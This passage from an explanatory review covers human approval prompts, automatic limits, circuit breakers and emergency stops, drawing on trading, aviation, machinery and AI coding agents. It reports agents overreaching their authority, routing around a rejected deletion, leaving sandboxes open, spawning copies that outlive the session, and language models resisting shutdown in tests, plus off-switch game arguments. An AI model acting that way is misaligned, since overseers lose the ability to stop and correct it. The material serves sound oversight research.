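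People did much better in an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which exceeded the agent's authority. Those who approved actions one at a time allowed 40.3% of the improper ones and stopped the rest. The tasks differed from Anthropic's, but the frequency of bad requests probably explains some of the gap. People who see bad requests this often soon learn to look for them, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session.

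Letting people write their own rules in advance did not help. In the initial sample, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than having people approve each action individually. Participants had set most rules to "ask", so they still had to make the same decisions later.

### Whether fewer approvals mean neglect

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure by itself shows that people are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

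People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent and intervene when something needs correcting, instead of checking each step.

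Another, simpler explanation for the rise in interruptions is that people who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing a request, so they have to interrupt instead. The count also includes interruptions that have little to do with safety, such as the 17% in which the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. But 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so the last two figures are probably too low.

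*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked what 400 people did, rather than what they reported, as they repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise.

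Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers pay less attention after repeated good experiences. But they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so the code may have improved. A reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, even when reading as carefully as before.

Testing reviewers with known errors can distinguish neglect from selective supervision, because selective supervisors would skip safe requests but keep catching dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate in long sessions fell to under a third of its early level, which suggests neglect. People seem more selective about larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely turned down because of taste and not danger, but the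 rejections show that users read plans and are willing to reject them.

Nobody appears to have run the same test on experienced users who let the agent work while they watch for trouble. In August 2026 Anthropic began making its automatic check the default on most of its paid plans, so many users now see far fewer approval requests. The older approval rates may not describe how these users treat the remaining requests.

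### Which errors a person can catch

People are most useful when they know something the agent does not. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent asked to "cancel my job" on a shared computer cluster searched for the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user could have recognized a colleague's job if the approval request showed its name and owner. When people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason (32%) was to provide missing technical context or a correction. Human supervision is therefore a promising way to catch misidentification, as long as the person has evidence beyond what misled the agent.

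A person may also know that an instruction is out of date; changed requirements accounted for 5% of the interruptions. A request for approval just before a deletion can remind someone that the agent is still working. A routine message may be ignored, as when Knight Capital did not act on 97 emails.

An approval prompt can reveal that an agent is overstepping by showing an unfamiliar login, a new recipient or a wider scope than the task requires. The person who assigned the work is often the best judge of what they meant to allow. But participants in the simulated day of agent actions approved two in five improper actions.

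Specification gaming is harder to catch because the work appears successful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks missed. The agent was not gaming the checks, but participants faced the same difficulty as someone supervising an agent that does.

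Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In one task, the code ignored refunds when calculating a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. They tested a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35, and recognized what it meant in 30. Most failures therefore happened because people checked the wrong thing, and a few because they misread the right evidence. Participants rated their certainty at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

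Knowledge of programming seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 16.7%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were very small, but the results suggest choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the subject over their experience with the tool.

People are least able to stop fast interaction effects, such as the 15-second price fall in the Flash Crash. Speed matters more here than the type of error, since the rise in the two book prices was also an interaction effect, but a person had days to stop it. Malfunctions also vary in speed, so an operator has time to shut down a robot that is drifting slowly off course, but not a gun that fires for an eighth of a second.

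### What makes an approval informative

The best argument for human approval is that the person responsible can apply knowledge that no program has. In tests on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, Anthropic's automatic check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. The user could have said whether they had consented. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

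But an approval adds little if people would have approved a dangerous request too. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. If people approve 97% of all requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, roughly the rates in Anthropic's data, about one approved request in 1,120 is dangerous. If they caught 90% of dangerous requests, the figure would be one in 9,700. The two rates come from different groups, so these figures are rough. An organization could measure how often its own reviewers approve dangerous requests by occasionally showing them a fake one that cannot run.

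Such tests might also restore attention for a while. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

One developer told Salerno and colleagues that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible. Reviewing only irreversible actions would leave few requests, but something would still have to identify those actions correctly.

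**Independent evidence.** In the hidden-defect study, an agent asked to check its own work often gave only a general reassurance. A reviewer needs evidence that could contradict the agent, such as a separate stock count, a list of expected flights or a test the agent did not write.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 cases of file damage partly to prompts that did not tell users what they were approving. A prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. A better prompt would list the files the script would delete and say whether they could be restored.

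What a system does when its operator does not respond also matters. The Patriot missile system's semi-automatic mode holds fire until an operator approves, while its automatic mode fires unless an operator objects. Waiting for approval is the better default when an agent is about to delete a database, but not always when a missile defence system is under attack.

A refusal should also specify what it covers. If a developer rejects one deletion command, the agent may look for another way to delete the same files. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between rejecting a single action and ruling out the whole approach.

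## Evidence on automatic limits and stops

Some harm happens too fast for a supervisor to prevent. For example, the burst from the gun at Lohatla may have lasted an eighth of a second. Four kinds of protection can act without waiting for a person. One is a pre-action limit, such as a cap on order size. Run-time assurance lets an agent act freely until a monitor detects that it is close to danger, then hands control to a simpler program that engineers have verified. A circuit breaker pauses a whole market or system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. An emergency stop halts one machine or program, and either a person or a sensor can trigger it.

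### Limits on trading orders

US law requires stockbrokers to use pre-action limits. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and Knight Capital later broke. A broker's system must reject any order that would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or that look like duplicates. The rule covers every order, whether a trader types it or a program generates it.

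Brokers choose their own thresholds but should be able to show how each one meaningfully limits their exposure. This flexibility makes sense because an order for a million shares may be routine for one customer and absurd for another, but it also lets firms set limits too loose to stop anything. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists faults it has found at firms, including unreasonable thresholds, types of order that firms had exempted from the checks, and temporary limit increases with no procedure for reversing them. FINRA does not report how often it found each fault.

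A company can review its controls regularly and still miss a gap in them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. It found that in its reviews, Knight had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

### Choosing a threshold

A tighter limit catches more failures but also causes more false halts. Suppose a coding agent completes 10,000 tasks a month, and in ten of them it starts deleting files it should keep. A monitor halts the agent when it deletes more than a set number of files in one task. Each false halt costs $20 of somebody's time. Each missed failure costs $5,000, or $500 if the company has good backups. The table ignores the few files the agent deletes before a halt, and all the numbers are invented.

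| Limit | False halts a month | Failures missed | Monthly cost | Monthly cost with backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 files | 1,500 | 0.5 | $32,500 | $30,250 |
| 50 files | 300 | 1 | $11,000 | $6,500 |
| 200 files | 40 | 3 | $15,800 | $2,300 |
| 1,000 files | 2 | 7 | $35,040 | $3,540 |

Without backups, the best of these limits is 50 files. Lowering the limit from 200 to 50 adds $5,200 in false-halt costs but saves $10,000 by catching two more failures. Lowering it again to 10 adds $24,000 and saves only $2,500. With backups, the best limit is 200 files, because a missed failure costs less.

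False halts also affect how people respond to real ones. At the 50-file limit, 300 of the 309 halts are false, so staff may start restarting the agent without checking why it stopped. If they did this after a third of the real halts, three more failures would get through and the monthly cost without backups would rise to $26,000. The looser limit would then be cheaper, provided that staff checked all 47 of its halts.

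Similarly, engineers gave the F-16 fighter six different systems to warn pilots that they were about to hit the ground, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, according to an engineer quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The warnings often came too early, so pilots got annoyed and ignored them or switched them off. Warnings also could not help a pilot who had passed out.

### Handing control to a simpler system

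In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with a system that takes control instead of only warning the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another jet told the student three times to recover. At about the third call, the system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

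The same arrangement can work when a program is flying. Engineers can build the monitor and the backup without knowing how the main controller works, which is useful when that controller is a neural network nobody can fully verify. They also don't have to verify the safety system again after each update to the main controller.

The difficult part is deciding when to take over. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no safety rule from states in which the system can still avoid breaking one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything, but it is too late to brake. If a car travels at speed *v*, can brake at a rate *a* and needs *t* seconds to respond, the monitor has to act while the distance to the wall is still more than

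*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 20 metres per second, with braking at 8 m/s² and a half-second delay, the stopping distance is 35 metres. A monitor set to 30 metres would act too late. One set to 100 metres would be safe but make the car hard to use.

The F-16 system had saved ten aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. The laboratory has an interest in reporting a high count, but the rescue of an unconscious pilot in a steep dive is hard to explain without the system. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

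Avoiding the ground is a favourable case because the ground does not move and the system has a map of it. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because they move. AFRL had successfully flight-tested a version that also avoids collisions in the air, but that version still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft when the laboratory reported on it. Measuring how close the next action is to causing harm is harder still for an agent that sends emails or edits databases.

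Many robots and vehicles use a version called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performing but unverified controller with a simple, verifiable backup, and switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). Unnecessary switching sacrifices the main controller's performance, so researchers have tried to reduce it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave the system several backups to choose from and calculated the safe region while it ran. Their design for mobile robots remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

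Regulated industries have started to accept the method. A standard from ASTM (2021), an international standards body, presents it as an alternative or addition to the usual assessment of each aircraft component during design. But the safety guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and it fails if the real vehicle behaves too differently from the model. The monitor also checks only the boundary that engineers set, so a monitor that prevents collisions with the ground would not stop a drone from flying to the wrong target at a safe height.

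### Three ways to stop a machine

An emergency stop needs no backup controller, but engineers still have to decide what happens to the machine's power. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, and the designer's risk assessment determines which ones a machine needs, according to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls. The hazards in the table are examples.

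| Category | What happens | A hazard it suits | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | A fault in the control system, which might not brake correctly | A heavy drum keeps spinning, or a load falls if no brake holds it |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | A fast roller that somebody is about to touch | The fault that caused the emergency also prevents the braking |
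| 2 | The machine brakes and the power stays on | A routine pause in which an arm has to keep holding a part | A faulty command starts the machine again |

Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes how the first two work on a robot arm. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. The arm makes this stop when it exceeds a safety limit or its safety-related controls develop a fault. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it is still, and then loses power.

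If a machine has no brakes that engage when the power is lost, cutting the power may stop it more slowly than powered braking. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that the motor coasts once the power is off and that outside forces can keep it moving. Suppose a trolley is moving at 2 metres per second. If friction slows it by 0.2 m/s², it rolls for ten seconds and ten metres after the power is cut. Powered brakes that slow it by 2 m/s² stop it in one second and one metre.

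wenglor's *Stop Category*, from a sensor manufacturer, warns that category 2 is not for use in danger. That makes sense, because a motor with power can start again.

An emergency stop button should not be the main protection on any machine, partly because somebody has to reach it in time. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", a backup for when guards and other precautions have failed.

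A self-driving car has to stop safely and in a safe place. Pulling over is usually sensible after a sensor failure, but when the Cruise car pulled over, it dragged the woman who was underneath it. A road vehicle therefore needs more than one safe state.

### Halting a whole market

When many agents cause a problem together, someone has to stop all of them. US exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if a major index such as the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day, according to MarketBeat, an investment website. An earlier version of this rule did not trigger during the 2010 Flash Crash because share prices fell by just under 10% and the threshold at that hour was 20%, as CME's chairman told the Senate in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010).

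A halt on one exchange can also send orders elsewhere. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, and Duffy believes that orders then moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. The times he gives fit this explanation for the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares sold for one cent within two minutes after the slowdown began, but not for the manufacturer 3M, whose price reached its low almost five minutes before its slowdown. CME also had a reason to portray the stock exchanges' slowdowns as worse than its own five-second pause.

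Regulators then introduced a pause across all exchanges for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) found that a single mistaken trade could trigger the pause, and that the pause did nothing to prevent that trade. The committee recommended adding price limits, which block trades outside a band around the recent average price. Trading can continue inside the band and returns to normal as soon as buyers appear. It pauses only if they don't appear within a short time.

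### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell early, pushing the price towards the threshold. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which prices become much more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support the model.

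The four US halts of March 2020 provide mixed evidence. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reported that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold. But prices that reach a threshold are usually falling fast anyway, so the acceleration alone does not show that the prospect of a halt pushed them down. On three of the four days, the market then stayed near the 7% level for most of the session. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. This is direct evidence against a rush to sell, although WFE's members run the halts.

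*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that when trading resumed after the same halts, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The halts probably helped buyers return, but it is less clear whether they also hastened the falls. The US exchanges and their industry advisers reviewed all four days in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

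China's experience was much worse. Its circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016, and halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved 5% and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that the circuit breaker closed the market on its first day and again on January 7, half an hour into the session. The second time, prices reached the 7% threshold one minute after the first halt ended, according to DW. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days, and said it had amplified volatility.

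China's thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who might need cash had a good reason to sell at once. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, and crossing the second stops trading for only 15 minutes. China's first threshold was also low for its market. By BOFIT's count, the system would have suspended trading 20 times the previous summer.

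*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) supports the regulator's explanation. For a small group of Chinese shares, the pull towards their individual price ceilings grew up to sixfold when the index neared the market-wide threshold. But a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so prices might have fallen steeply even without a circuit breaker. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing halts on volatility instead of price, which reduces the magnet effect in its model.

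### Stopping a language-model agent

A language-model agent does damage through files, accounts and networks, so limits should apply there. A sandbox is a computing environment in which the agent can work without touching anything outside. Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords and tokens the agent uses, so that other services reject its commands. Delays and rollbacks limit the damage from commands that get through.

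A sandbox protects outsiders only if the agent cannot reach outside systems from it, and in Anthropic's four incidents the agent could. The testers could have found the mistake by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before starting the agent.

An automatic check and a delay work better together because they fail in different ways. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, and in user reports, 83% of users noticed file damage at once. If a check blocked 89% of harmful deletions, the system held the rest for 48 hours, and users noticed 83% of those in time, about 2% of the harmful deletions would become final, compared with 11% for the check alone. These rates come from different tasks, and deletions that get past the check may also be harder for people to notice, so the true figure could be higher. Backups can often restore what is deleted despite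 both safeguards, as they did in Kaya and colleagues' tests.

Only the few irreversible actions need a delay, since delaying every action would make an agent useless. The delay has to apply to commands from programs as well as people, and at PocketOS it did not apply to those from programs.

### What a stop leaves behind

Halting an agent does not undo what it has already done. In the European Union, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" for emergencies. Under ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, the firm must be able to withdraw all of its orders, or any subset of them, immediately with a single decision. It does not need one physical button, and it can use gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market. FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to have a kill function,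 which a firm can ask them to use if it cannot delete its own orders.

The underlying article, also titled *Kill functionality*, applies only to orders that nobody has yet accepted. If Knight had used such a function after five minutes, it would still have held an unwanted position of about $740 million, by the earlier estimate. Somebody would then have had to decide how quickly to sell, because selling too fast moves the price. A program that stops after buying shares but before making a matching sale can even leave its owner with more risk than before.

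A stopped vehicle can block a road, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco, and a stopped agent can leave a database half-changed. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new table, deleting each original after copying it, and somebody stops it after 600. Neither table is complete. If the agent had made the changes in a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all, the database would have restored the 600 deleted originals. Transactions seldom extend across several companies' systems, though, so if the agent has also charged customers' cards, someone has to refund them separately.

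An agent may also have started copies of itself or scheduled tasks on other computers, and these can keep running after the main program closes. Revoking the credentials they share can cut them all off, but some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. The European rule on kill functions requires a firm to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A similar register of everything an agent has started would show a supervisor what else to stop.

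### The off-switch game

A stop also has to work on an agent that might interfere with it. Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. It wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure of *U*, which could be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. Being off is worth 0. If the human knows *U* and chooses well, she allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Without her, the robot can do no better than max(E[*U*], 0). The basic result is

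E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

This holds because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action gains 10 and a 20% chance that it loses 30. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

The result assumes that the human understands the action and that asking her carries no penalty. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting in this example is worth 8 − 14*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below about 43%. A more confident robot should wait only if she errs much less often. If it estimates a 1% chance of harm, for example, the limit is about 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give its passenger an off switch. *The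 AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the human can make mistakes, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain.

Designers could make a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but that would make it less useful. A more serious objection is that the robot has to be uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an error in how programmers describe the possible goals can remove the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. This is a serious weakness because people most need an off switch when the programmers have made a mistake. Carey would prefer systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Run-time assurance is also meant to limit how much of a system has to be right.

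Another objection, made in *Updated deference*, is that an agent that has learned everything it can from watching people has no further reason to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. *Updated deference is not a strong argument* disputes that the objection is a good reason to reject the approach. If the robot has learned what people want, ignoring them may do little harm. The danger is a robot that is confident and wrong, which brings back Carey's objection.

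The robot may also know something the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the agent knows which version the code suits. The four combinations of running version and suitable version are equally likely.

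| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs version 1 code without asking and waits only with version 2 code. An agent that shares the human's goals can therefore still have a reason to bypass a rational human. If the agent could tell her which version the code suits, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human only some of the missing information can make the agent defer less.

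In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The results concern idealized agents and do not predict what any particular language model will do, but they are still a good reason to keep the stop, its credentials and its logs where the agent cannot change them.

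### What current rules require

The rules for weapons, trading and robotics mostly require a limit or a way to stop. The table shows which of the six types of error each rule leaves uncovered.

| Rules | Main requirement | Errors left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive | Finish an engagement within the intended time and area, or break off or ask for further input | Misidentification or a stale order within that time and area |
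| US market access rule | Block orders that exceed preset limits or look mistaken | Interaction effects among firms that each stay within their limits |
| EU kill function | Cancel all waiting orders at once | Any error that nobody notices, and positions the firm already holds |
| European machinery rules | Provide emergency stops on almost all machines | Stale orders and specification gaming that look like normal work |
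| EU AI Act | Let the people overseeing a high-risk system halt it in a safe state | Specification gaming that looks like success, and systems outside the high-risk class |

Some of these rules are changing. The revision of the Pentagon's weapons directive is overdue. A new EU regulation on machinery is due to replace the current directive in January 2027. The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk requirements, including the one on stopping. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

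The trading rules are more settled. The UK kept the kill function after leaving the EU, and the US SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the market-wide halts permanent. But the market access rule does not apply to futures, so it would not have covered the program that sold E-minis during the Flash Crash. CME made its own credit checks mandatory in June 2010, but a credit check tests whether a customer can afford a trade, and the fund group was selling futures to hedge shares it already owned.
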